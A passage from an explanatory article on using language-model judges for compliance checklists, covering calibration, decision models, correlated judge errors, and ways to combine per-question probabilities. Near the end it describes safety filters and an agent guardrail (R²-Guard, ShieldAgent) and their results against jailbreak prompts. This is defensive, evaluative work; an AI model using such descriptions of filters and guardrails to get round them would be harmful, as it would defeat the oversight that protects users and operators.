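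Repeated sampling works without such access. If the judge answers "yes" in eight samples out of ten, the question probability is 0.8. For a judge that answers directly, this is only a rough estimate of the token probability. If the true value is 0.8, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13. Sampling is more useful when the judge reasons first, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning, whereas the final token probability depends on only one. However, ten samples can cost ten times as much as one. Sampling also needs some randomness in the output, which not every provider lets users control, and it cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

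Asking the judge to add a line such as "confidence: 85" adds only a few tokens and works with any model. But the model generates that number like any other text, and nothing makes it match how often the model is right. Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models overstate their confidence. They also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on four rules for AI-written recruitment text, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On three of the rules, token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.72 and 0.84 against 0.85, 0.63 and 0.61 for stated confidence. On the fourth, about overpromising, stated confidence did better, with 0.74 against 0.60. AUROC doesn't measure whether probabilities match the actual rate of correct verdicts, so even the better signal may need recalibration.

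A decision model takes a text, one or more questions and the permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer, so there is no need to extract one from generated text. Two examples are TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The Decider is a fine-tuned open-weight language model with a component that scores the permitted answers in place of the layer that generates text. In October 2026, Jev cost $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decider cost $0.02, with free output for both. Neither model gives reasons, so someone auditing a surprising answer has only the probabilities to examine.

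Both models also return a "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a probability. With K permitted answers, it is roughly (K × p − 1)/(K − 1), where p is the probability of the most likely answer. If there are three permitted answers and p is 0.8, the confidence is 0.7. The probability to use for the question is p, which is 0.8 here.

### Decision models against language-model judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and the Decider with three fast, inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs, each made up of one text and one criterion. The pairs came from seven public benchmarks with human labels and were arranged in nine panels.

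Only two panels consist entirely of yes/no criteria, as a compliance checklist does. RiceChem has 819 pairs from 121 students' chemistry answers, graded by teaching assistants. HealthBench has 406 pairs from 200 chatbot replies about health, labelled by physicians. The other seven panels mostly ask for a rating on three to five levels, such as the grammar of a learner's essay.

The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and far cheaper. Each decision model had 27 comparisons, one with each of three language models on each of nine panels. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four, while the Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. Many of the remaining comparisons were too imprecise to show that the judges were equally accurate. Judging all 5,003 pairs cost about $0.06 with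 either decision model, compared with $1.84 with Luna, $4.18 with DeepSeek and $20.59 with Gemini.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured calibration only on the two yes/no panels and only for the decision models. They asked each question in three ways: on its own, with an instruction that defined "met" and "unmet", and as a choice between "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess" with the same instruction.

| Model and form of the question | RiceChem accuracy | AUROC | ECE | HealthBench accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
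|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, question alone | 69.4% | 0.80 | 0.077 | 76.4% | 0.83 | 0.074 |
| Jev, with definitions | 80.1% | 0.86 | 0.056 | 77.3% | 0.84 | 0.070 |
| Jev, three-way choice | 81.0% | 0.85 | 0.096 | 77.1% | 0.84 | 0.073 |
| Decider, question alone | 76.6% | 0.85 | 0.108 | 79.6% | 0.89 | 0.097 |
| Decider, with definitions | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.084 | 71.9% | 0.78 | 0.148 |
| Decider, three-way choice | 80.3% | 0.86 | 0.087 | 75.4% | 0.84 | 0.139 |

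Jev's probabilities were off by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, which is good for raw scores. They also indicated which answers were more likely to be wrong. With the definitions, Jev was wrong on nearly half of the pairs it gave a probability close to 0.5, but on fewer than 10% of those it gave a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. The Decider was overconfident on HealthBench. For criteria it gave a probability of at least 0.875, the average was 0.95, but the physicians considered only 78% of them met. For criteria it gave less than 0.125, the average was 0.04, but the physicians considered 20% met.

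The most accurate version was not always the best calibrated. On RiceChem, Jev was far more accurate with the three-way choice than with the question alone, but its ECE was worse. The definitions raised Jev's accuracy on RiceChem by 10.7 points but lowered the Decider's on HealthBench by 7.6. Jev's largest loss on a single HealthBench criterion was 30.8 points, on a criterion that a reply meets if it contains no inaccuracies that could lead to harm. The instruction defined "met" as the thing described being present in the text, which may confuse a judge when the criterion requires something to be absent. That loss was measured on at most 13 pairs, but prohibitions in a compliance checklist also require something to be absent, so a question like "Is it free of disallowed content?" should come with a definition that fits it.

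The study cannot show whether decision models are better calibrated than language models, because the language models returned only a verdict and an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch did not collect token probabilities or prompt the models for a confidence estimate.

### Confident errors and second opinions

Confident mistakes are dangerous because any check that examines only doubtful answers will miss them. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of the seven rating panels, 84 in total, and looked up the three language models' answers on the same pairs. Of those 252 answers, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake.

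Some repetition is expected, since all the judges might, for example, grade essays harshly. The independence baseline accounts for this by measuring how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. At that rate, 50.3% of the answers would have repeated Jev's mistake. For the Decider's most confident errors, the language models repeated the mistake 86.5% of the time, against a baseline of 47.9%.

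The pattern also appears on yes/no questions. On HealthBench, the language models repeated Jev's 12 most confident errors in 32 of 36 answers, compared with 10 predicted by the baseline. They repeated the Decider's in 16 of 36 answers, compared with about 9 predicted by the baseline.

Some of these errors may come from disputable labels. On the six rating panels with several raters per text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors fell on pairs where the raters had disagreed. Disagreement cannot explain the errors on HealthBench, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12. Other errors probably come from unwritten conventions that the raters followed. For example, one criterion is met if a reply uses the fact supplied with the conversation. In 18 cases no fact was supplied, and the raters counted the criterion as met, but each language model answered "no" in 12 or 13 of them. The judges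 may also have learned the same habits in training. For example, the Decider's developers labeled some of its training data with a model from the same family as Luna.

Whatever the cause, a language model that agrees with a decision model's confident answer provides little evidence that the answer is right. This limits what a cascade can achieve. In a cascade, a cheap judge answers everything, keeps the answers in which it is confident and passes the rest to a second judge. Since the second judge's answers to the doubtful items are the same with or without the cascade, the gain over using the second judge alone is

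gain = share kept × (first judge's accuracy on kept items − second judge's accuracy on them)

On HealthBench, the best cascade with Jev in front passed 136 of the 406 pairs to Gemini, those with a probability between 0.28 and 0.72. Gemini was right on 72.1% of these and Jev on 59.6%, so passing them on was sensible. But Gemini alone would have got the same ones right, so the cascade could only beat it on the 270 pairs that Jev kept. Only Jev was right on 18 of those and only Gemini on 10, which put the cascade eight correct answers ahead of Gemini alone. This lead of 2.0 percentage points could easily be luck.

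That figure is also optimistic, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same pairs to choose the cut-off and to measure the gain. When they chose it on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the gain fell to 1.5 points. This was still Jev's largest gain on any panel. On six of the nine panels, the cascade did worse than the best single judge. With the Decider as the first judge, the largest gain was 1.2 points. Using more expensive models as second judges did not help much either. Even with the most favourable cut-offs, no cascade beat the best single judge, cheap or expensive, by more than 1.7 points.

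The savings are more convincing. A cascade that ran Jev first and was designed to match the best language model cost less than half as much on seven of the nine panels, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A compliance team could use such a cascade to reduce its bill, but to catch confident errors it needs a check that makes different mistakes, such as human review of a random sample of confident answers.

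### One question per call or the whole list

The judge can answer each checklist question in a separate call or the whole list in one. A judge that sees all the questions together may show a halo effect, as when teachers who like a student's essay mark its spelling too generously. Rao and Callison-Burch chose separate calls for Autorubric to limit halo effects and keep the judge from confusing one criterion with another. Other experiments are needed to test whether separate calls achieve this.

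To test whether earlier answers influence later ones, Wei and colleagues put the questions in one conversation, filled in every earlier answer as "Yes", then as "No", and checked whether the answer to the next question changed. It changed more often as the number of earlier answers grew, and tended to change more often in smaller models. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the answers on a real checklist are rarely all the same. Still, if a language model writes its answers in order, the token probability for the fourth depends on the three already written. On the refusal checklist, a wrong "no" about declining clearly could lower the judge's probability for the apology question.

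Rao and Callison-Burch first gave the three language models one criterion per call, then reran all nine panels with each text's whole list, up to ten criteria, in one call. Between the two runs, Luna changed 24.3% of its verdicts, DeepSeek 22.6% and Gemini 11.6%. Part of this was ordinary variation, since repeating the whole-list calls on a tenth of the texts changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts, respectively. On those texts, switching to whole-list calls changed more verdicts than repeating them did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update might account for some of the difference.

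Accuracy changed much less. On the two yes/no panels, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points, and only 4 of the 27 differences across all nine panels were significant. Asking the whole list raised accuracy by about 6 points for Luna and Gemini on the essays, but lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on a panel of long answers to questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on a panel of assistant replies. It also didn't make errors more independent. The language models repeated 96.8% of Jev's most confident errors, about the same as before. The asking mode can therefore affect whether a particular text passes, even if it makes little difference to average accuracy.

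Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost was in the reasoning and explanations, which the models produce for each criterion in either mode. Prompt order also affects the cost, because many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. RocketEval's separate calls take advantage of this discount by sharing everything before the question. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the text, so Luna's discount covered little beyond the general instructions, and the text was charged at full price every time. For separate calls, it is therefore cheaper to put the text first and the question last.

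Asking each question in a separate call is the safer default, because each probability then depends only on the text and that question. Decision models are designed to take the whole list at once, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether questions in the same request affect each other's answers. An effect like this is easy to check for by asking each question alone and then with the others on a few dozen texts, and comparing the probabilities.

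### Recalibrating each question

To recalibrate a question, someone compares the judge's probabilities with people's answers to that question and fits a correction. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, a and b. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = eᵇ × (old odds)ᵃ

If a is below 1, it pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3), and 0.1 becomes 0.25. This would suit the Decider on HealthBench, which was overconfident at both ends. The other number, b, moves all probabilities in one direction. Setting b to −0.69 halves the odds, so 0.9 becomes 0.82, which would suit a judge that gives "yes" too high a probability. As long as a is positive, the question's AUROC does not change. Repeated sampling often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which the formula cannot change, so these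 need to be moved slightly towards 0.5 first.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of "yes". Suppose equal numbers of refusals score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on whether they avoid criticising the user, and people answer "yes" for 40%, 60%, 50% and 90% of them, respectively. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and maps the four scores to 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90. It can correct errors that don't fit Platt scaling's formula, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling because it estimates each step from the labels at that step alone.

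The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. If people answer "yes" for 80% of texts with a given score, an estimate from 20 labels has a standard error of 0.09, from 100 labels 0.04 and from 400 labels 0.02. An isotonic fit with five steps would need about 500 labels, spread evenly across the steps, to estimate each one with a standard error of about 0.04. Platt scaling uses every label to estimate two numbers, so it can help with far fewer labels. Sarkar's adjustment, which greatly reduced the ECE on financial advertisements, used only 20 labels.

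The total can be misleading if one answer is rare. Qi and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model for each of six rules, on 364 to 475 labelled cases per rule, to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. They used features of the judge's written reasoning instead of token probabilities. In cross-validation, which tests each fit on cases left out of it, the ECE ranged from 0.021 to 0.115. The judge had made only two mistakes in 471 cases on the rule with the worst ECE, and three in 475 on the rule with the best. With so few mistakes, neither figure reliably indicates how the fit would perform on new errors.

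Compliance checks often have this problem. If 2% of refusals contain disallowed content, a random sample of 100 will include about two. Labeling extra refusals that the judge gave a low or middling probability of complying is more efficient than labeling more at random. Choosing texts by score does not by itself bias the correction, because it does not change how often texts with a given score comply. Collecting known violations does change how often they comply, so the fit must then allow for it.

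People also have to label each question separately, because a verdict on the whole rule does not show which requirement failed. Labeling 100 refusals with the six-question refusal checklist takes 600 answers, although a person can answer all six questions after reading a refusal once.

Fitting one correction to all the questions takes fewer labels, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel. This happened in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, on a panel of 72 chatbot replies with two yes/no criteria. Jev marked 90.3% of the replies as understandable, compared with 68.1% for the raters, and 37.5% as using the supplied fact, compared with 58.3% for the raters. Across both criteria, Jev answered "yes" 63.9% of the time and the raters 63.2%. A pooled check of the "yes" rate would find almost nothing to correct, although Jev was about 20 points too lenient on the first criterion and 20 too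 strict on the second. The ECEs on RiceChem and HealthBench pool 27 and 34 criteria, respectively, so they could hide similar errors.

Pooling can also hide a question on which the judge's confidence is useless. On the panel of long answers, Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 when all three criteria were pooled. On the factual accuracy criterion alone, the AUROC was 0.41, and Jev was wrong in 59% of cases, compared with 17 to 18% on the other two criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch singled out this criterion after seeing the results, so the figure may overstate the problem. But if confidence carries no information about a question, recalibration can do little more than give every text that question's average rate.

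When labels are scarce, the team can fit one value of a for all the questions and a separate b for each. This corrects questions that are too strict or too lenient, and needs fewer labels than a full fit for every question. To test any of these corrections, the team should hold back whole texts. If some answers about the same refusal are used for fitting and others for testing, a misreading that affects several answers will appear in both sets and make the correction look better than it is.

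## Combining answers by the logic of the rule

A strict rule requires several things at once, but the probability for each question covers only one of them. Suppose a judge checks a refusal and gives a probability of 0.97 that it declines clearly, 0.90 that it apologises, 0.95 that it avoids criticising the user and 0.98 that it contains no disallowed content. Even if all four numbers are calibrated, the probability that the refusal complies with the rule also depends on whether the four requirements tend to fail together.

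### The product and its limits

Probability theory gives an exact formula, the chain rule. With D, A, N and F for the four requirements, and P(A | D) for the probability that the reply apologises given that it declines clearly,

P(D ∧ A ∧ N ∧ F) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(N | D ∧ A) × P(F | D ∧ A ∧ N)

The checklist gives P(A), not P(A | D). The two are equal if the requirements are independent, meaning that knowing whether some of them hold doesn't change the probability that the others do. In that case the chain rule reduces to a product, 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.81.

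A team could ask the judge for the conditional probabilities instead, but a language model's answers may be inconsistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a statistical test for such inconsistency, which would also work on a judge. The test multiplies three such probabilities and compares the product with the probability the model gives for all three events together.

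Without any assumption about dependence, the question probabilities still limit the answer. The limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and for n requirements they are

max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min p

The upper bound holds because the chance that a reply satisfies all four requirements cannot exceed its chance of satisfying the hardest one, here the apology at 0.90. For the lower bound, the probabilities of failure add up to 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.20. The chance of at least one failure is at most this total, and equals it only if no two failures ever coincide, so the chance of compliance is at least 0.80. The true value is therefore between 0.80 and 0.90. The mean of the four numbers, 0.95, is above this range, as the mean always is unless all the probabilities are equal.

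The product is close to the bottom of the range because rare, independent failures seldom coincide. It is too low, here by as much as 0.09, if the failures coincide more often than they would by chance, and too high, by at most 0.01, if they coincide less often.

Splitting a rule into more questions makes the combined verdict rely more on an assumption about how the answers depend on each other. With ten questions at 0.95 each, the probability that all ten pass is 0.60 if the answers are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95 depending on how they are related. As long as the lower bound stays above zero, the width of this range is the sum of the failure probabilities minus the largest one, so each added question with some chance of failure widens it.

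The bounds can also expose contradictions. A holistic probability of 0.93 for the refusal would conflict with the judge's 0.90 for the apology, because a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasting by language models, includes 50 English items that check for this mistake. The five models tested made it in 0 to 10% of cases. A judge that makes this mistake has given at least one wrong probability, though avoiding it doesn't make a judge calibrated.

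### Why calibrated questions are not enough

Suppose the judge gives each of 100 refusals a 0.8 probability of containing an apology and a 0.8 probability of avoiding criticism. If 80 contain an apology and 80 avoid criticism, the judge's answers to both questions are perfectly calibrated. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| | Same refusals fail both | Failures independent | Different refusals fail |
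|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Fail only the apology | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Fail only on criticism | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Fail both | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The correct probability of passing both is 0.80 in the first column, 0.64 in the second and 0.60 in the third. The product is 0.64 in every column, so its ECE is 0.16, 0 and 0.04. The minimum is 0.80 in every column, with an ECE of 0, 0.16 and 0.20.

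Any other formula that uses only the question probabilities has the same problem. The inputs are the same in all three columns, so the output must be the same, and it can be right in only one. Recalibrating the questions doesn't help, because they are already calibrated. Telling the cases apart requires labels for both requirements on the same refusals, or labels for compliance with the whole rule.

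### Related requirements and related errors

Failures to meet different requirements can occur together because of the texts or because of the judge. For example, a curt refusal may both leave out the apology and criticise the user. This dependence between the requirements would exist even if nobody judged the replies.

Related requirements don't automatically make the product wrong, because only the doubt that remains after the judge has read the text needs to be independent. A judge that recognises curt replies gives them low probabilities on both questions and gives polite replies high ones. If the judge is always right and certain, the probabilities are all zeros and ones, and their product is correct however strongly the requirements are related. The product fails in the first column of the table because the judge gave the same 0.8 to the 20 replies that broke both requirements and the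 80 that broke neither.

The assumption that answers are independent can matter little when most of them are treated as certain. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could satisfy three formatting requirements in one response. Two judges checked each requirement. If they agreed, the team set the probability of a pass to 0 or 1. If they disagreed, the team estimated it from human review of a sample of such cases, then multiplied the probabilities for the three requirements. The judges agreed on 88% of the requirements, so many products contain at most one uncertain number and don't need the independence assumption. But if both judges make the same mistake, the method treats the wrong answer as certain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they neither reviewed the agreed answers nor estimated the dependence between answers.

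Correlated errors come from the judge. If it misses the sarcasm in "So sorry, genius", it may credit an apology and overlook an insult. Under all-must-pass, correlated errors reduce false fails but let through more texts with several faults. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant texts on each of ten questions. It would reject about 40% of compliant texts if its errors were independent, but only 5% if they always fell on the same texts. Suppose also that some texts break two requirements, and the judge misses each breach 10% of the time. About 1% of these texts would pass if the misses were independent, and 10% if they always coincided.

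Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured both kinds of dependence on the same data. Each science question had its own ten-item checklist. Zhu assembled short answers to the questions from known sentences, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts on 180 answers. The average correlation between items was 0.098 for the correct verdicts and 0.063 for the judge's errors.

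These correlations are small, but they add up over ten items. The variance in the number of errors per answer was 0.72, compared with the 0.47 expected if errors were independent. Part of the difference arose because some items were harder than others: five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Allowing each item its own error rate raised the expected variance to 0.59, and the remaining difference reflects some clustering of errors within answers.

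Nearly all of the judge's errors were acceptances of missing claims. It accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with a statement about an expansion valve that the answer never made. With all-must-pass, such a judge would rarely fail a complete answer but would miss some omissions. Zhu tested only one judge, and matching repeated sentences is easier than most compliance checks. Zhu also chose at random which claims each answer contained, whereas requirements may be more closely related in ordinary texts.

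One cause of correlated errors is the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an essay influences its scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied this effect using 12 judges and 2,377 student essays, and found no credible evidence that it was stronger in the judges than in trained people. Scoring each quality in a separate call, rather than all of them in one call, halved the effect. This supports asking checklist questions separately, although the study used graded scores, not yes/no answers.

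Multiplying pass rates that come from different texts is also risky. Gao and colleagues had one model answer each instruction three times, with one formatting requirement each time, and multiplied the three pass probabilities. The average product was 70.5%, but when a single response had to meet all three requirements, the figure was 64.4%. Each requirement was harder to meet when combined with the others, and the individual pass rates fell by 2.8 to 4.0 points, which is enough to explain the gap even if the failures were independent.

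### Alternatives, exceptions and conditions

When a rule accepts either of two things, the probability that at least one is present is

P(H ∨ W) = P(H) + P(W) − P(H ∧ W)

Suppose a reply must include a helpline or a website, and the judge gives a probability of 0.6 for the helpline and 0.5 for the website. If the two are independent, the probability that the reply complies is 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.80. Without that assumption, it could range from 0.60, if the website appears only alongside the helpline, to 1.00, if every reply has at least one of them. When the answers tend to be yes together, the product formula gives too high a result for "or", whereas it gave too low a result for "and".

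An exception works like an alternative, but it matters only when the main requirement fails. With the exception Q, which allows disallowed content if all of it is quoted from the user, the probability that this part of the rule holds is

P(F) + P(not F) × P(Q | not F)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.30 that the reply is free of disallowed content, and 0.90 that any such content is a quotation, the probability that the reply complies is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.93. This formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, but the 0.90 must be the probability for replies that do contain disallowed content.

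The same reasoning covers conditional clauses. A text breaks one only if the clause applies and the text fails to do what it requires, so

P(clause holds) = 1 − P(applies) × P(breach | applies)

Suppose a user writes, "I can't do this any more." The judge gives a 0.3 probability that this refers to self-harm and, if it does, a 0.4 probability that the reply fails to acknowledge the distress. The clause then holds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the clause is independent of the other four requirements, adding it lowers the probability that the refusal complies from 0.81 to 0.72. Without assuming independence, the probability that all five requirements hold is between 0.68 and 0.88.

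The judge should therefore answer the second question assuming that the clause applies: "Suppose the user is referring to self-harm. Does the reply acknowledge their distress?" Without the first sentence, a judge that is unsure whether the user meant self-harm may answer "no" because it sees no distress to acknowledge, and the formula would then count the same uncertainty twice.

Multiplying the probabilities of clauses can also give the wrong result when the clauses share a question. Suppose a second clause requires a helpline whenever the user mentions self-harm. There is a 0.2 chance that the user has mentioned it. If so, the reply has a 0.5 chance of acknowledging the distress and, independently, a 0.5 chance of giving a helpline. Each clause holds with probability 0.90, and multiplying them gives 0.81. But both clauses hold whenever the user has not mentioned self-harm, so the correct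 probability is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A safer general method is to list every combination of answers, work out the probability of each, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy the rule. This counts a shared question only once. Three questions have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so a computer can easily handle an ordinary checklist. Assigning the probabilities still requires an assumption about whether and how the answers depend on each other.

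Some rules tolerate a few failures. If the requirements are independent, the probability of at most one failure is the product of the question probabilities, multiplied by

1 + Σ (1 − p)/p

The 1 stands for no failures, and each term in the sum replaces one pass with a failure. For the refusal with four requirements, this raises the probability from 0.81 to 0.99. When n questions all have the same probability p, the general formula for at most k failures is

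P(at most k failures) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × pⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j questions fail. For ten questions at 0.95, allowing one failure raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.91.

Dependence between answers can lower the pass rate of a rule that allows one failure. The ten questions produce half a failure per text on average. If all the failures fall on different texts, no text has two, and every text passes. If they come in pairs, a quarter of the texts have two failures, and only 75% pass. Under a rule that allows no failures, separate failures would instead give the lowest pass rate.

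A tolerance should cover only the requirements that the rule treats as minor. Allowing at most one failure overall would pass a polite, clear refusal that contains disallowed content. The writer can instead require F and allow one failure among the other three, which gives the example refusal a 0.97 probability of complying if the answers are independent.

### Choosing between the product, the minimum and yes/no answers

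In many checklists, the judge answers each question yes or no, and the text passes if every answer is favourable. This amounts to rounding each probability at 0.5 instead of combining the probabilities. This table compares that method with the product and the minimum.

| Question probabilities | Possible range | Product | Minimum | All-must-pass on yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Pass |
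| Ten at 0.95 | 0.50–0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Pass |
| Ten at 0.90 | 0–0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Pass |
| One at 0.45, nine at 0.99 | 0.36–0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | Fail |

Rounding works well when every probability is close to 0 or 1, but it discards small doubts that may matter together. If ten questions each have a probability of 0.90, rounding makes every answer "yes", even though the text is more likely to break the rule than obey it if the answers are independent.

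The minimum is right if the other requirements fail only in texts where the weakest one fails too. That is a reasonable assumption for duplicate questions or questions that depend on the same ambiguous phrase. Otherwise the minimum is too high, because it ignores every doubt except the largest. Sparrow predicted whether a dialogue broke any rule by taking the largest violation probability, which is equivalent to taking the minimum probability of compliance. Qian and colleagues used a softened minimum to combine the parts of a split criterion while refining their checklists, so that one low answer pulled the whole score down.

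The product takes the doubt about every question into account but assumes the questions are independent. It also magnifies calibration errors. Suppose a judge gives each of ten questions 0.95, but texts with that score satisfy each requirement only 90% of the time. The error of 0.05 per question grows to 0.25 in the product, which is 0.60 with the judge's numbers and 0.35 with the correct ones. The minimum would carry over an error of only 0.05, although it would still overstate the chance that independent requirements are all met. An ECE that looks acceptable for single questions can therefore be far too large for a long checklist.

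A compromise is to group questions that share a likely source of error, take the minimum probability within each group, and multiply the results. In the refusal example, the answers about the apology and the criticism may both depend on how the judge reads the tone. Their minimum is 0.90, and multiplying it by 0.97 and 0.98 gives 0.86. Grouping still assumes something about dependence, but it is easier to defend than treating all four questions as unrelated. Labelled verdicts on the whole rule can show whether grouping improves calibration.

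### How much the aggregator matters

The security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues shows that how the answers are combined can matter more than how the questions are worded. The generated checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports when every answer had to be Yes, and three rounds of rewording did not change that. When the team kept the judge's answers but allowed at most one No, the share rose to 69.4%.

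The relaxed checklist was not necessarily better, because it may also have let more flawed reports through. The paper's results for another checklist, which a model had revised using labelled reports, suggest how large this effect can be. That checklist caught all 72 flawed reports, but 24 of them failed only one question. Allowing one "No" would pass those 24 and cut the share caught to 67%. In the storage environment, the hand-written checklist caught five flawed reports, four of them through a single question. Allowing one "No" makes up for an invented requirement, but it also lets through any fault that only one question catches.

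Requiring a text to pass every question can also reject many correct texts when the questions are slightly too strict. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of correct texts and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct texts pass, although no single question looks faulty. Asgari and colleagues tested this reasoning on 12 versions of their checklists. They multiplied the questions' pass rates on correct reports within each environment, and the result was within two percentage points of the share that passed the whole checklist.

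The close match is weaker evidence for independence than it appears. Each environment had only three correct reports, and on some questions all three failed. In the storage environment, one revised checklist had three such questions, about remediation advice, a second logging problem and minor security gaps. When every report fails a question, the product of the pass rates and the share of reports that pass the whole checklist are both zero, whether or not the answers are independent. The method is still useful for measuring how much each question lowers the pass rate, but the result doesn't show that a judge's doubts about ordinary texts are independent.

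The aggregator also mattered on RAGTruth, a public dataset of AI-written answers and summaries that people had checked against their sources. As the checklist grew from three to six to ten questions, the share of faithful responses that passed fell from 77.5% to 55.6% and then 41.2%. The share of unfaithful responses caught went from 92.5% to 96.2% and then 95.0%, so adding the last four questions made many more faithful responses fail without catching more unfaithful ones. One of the ten questions ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports. About half of the faithful responses in the question-answering task failed it. Responses in that task often had to connect information from several passages.

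When the judge read the same ten requirements as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of the faithful responses passed. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the aggregator, since the judge could now pass a response despite a borderline inference. The paragraph may also have changed how the judge interpreted each requirement, so changing the aggregator while keeping the answers fixed isolates its effect better.

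### Logic with weighted rules

Listing every combination of answers also lets the aggregator give less weight to combinations that make little sense. Suppose a judge gives a high probability that a message contains instructions for self-harm but a low probability that it concerns self-harm at all. These probabilities can't both be right, but simply multiplying them would not account for the conflict.

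*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies this idea to a safety filter. Existing moderation models estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several categories, such as self-harm or sexual content, and the probability that it is unsafe overall. People write rules that connect the categories. One rule might be that self-harm instructions imply self-harm, and another that self-harm implies an unsafe text. Each rule has a weight that determines how strongly the system discounts combinations of categories that break it.

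A combination of true and false values for all the variables is called a possible world. The system scores each one by

score = (product of the probabilities of its values) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

It then adds up the scores of all the worlds in which the text is unsafe and divides that sum by the total score of all worlds. This kind of model is called a Markov logic network.

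Suppose the moderation models give a text a 0.7 probability of involving self-harm but only a 0.4 probability of being unsafe. The only rule is that a text involving self-harm is unsafe. Its weight of 1.39 quadruples the score of any world that satisfies the rule.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product | Satisfies the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.28 | Yes | 1.12 |
| Yes | No | 0.42 | No | 0.42 |
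| No | Yes | 0.12 | Yes | 0.48 |
| No | No | 0.18 | Yes | 0.72 |

The unsafe worlds have a total score of 1.60 out of 2.74, so the probability that the text is unsafe rises from 0.40 to 0.58. It would stay at 0.40 with a weight of zero and rise to 0.69 with an extremely large weight, which in effect removes the second world. The result therefore depends heavily on the weight, and may not be calibrated even if the inputs are.

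The number of worlds doubles with each variable, so 20 variables produce about a million worlds. To save time, Kang and Li also tested a version that groups closely related categories and works through the groups one after another. This version took about 6% as long on the logical step and had the same average performance.

R²-Guard had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.869 across six datasets. Like AUROC, this measures how well a system ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. An ensemble that used the same moderation models but took the highest category score averaged 0.816. R²-Guard scored higher on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.11, which is good evidence that modelling the relationships improved the ranking.

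R²-Guard's results against jailbreaks, prompts altered to get past a safety filter, are harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 98.7% of the altered prompts on average, against 74.7% for the ensemble. But the test contained only unsafe prompts, so it could not measure false alarms. A system that raised all its scores would also do better on this test, even if it wrongly flagged more safe prompts.

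*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applied weighted rules to AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. A language model extracts the rules from policy documents. One rule, based on the software company GitLab's policies, forbids an agent from deleting confidential data if the user is not authorised. Before the agent acts, ShieldAgent collects the relevant rules and uses search and moderation tools to help decide whether each condition is true or false. It then compares the world in which the agent acts with the world in which it does not.

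Suppose the data is confidential, the user is not authorised, and the rule against deletion has a weight of 2. The world where the data is deleted breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1. The world where the data is left alone satisfies the rule and scores e² ≈ 7.4. If these are the only two worlds, their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. ShieldAgent allows an action only if the probability of the world with the action, minus the probability of the world without it, is at least some threshold. Here the difference is −0.76, so ShieldAgent would block the deletion if the threshold were zero.

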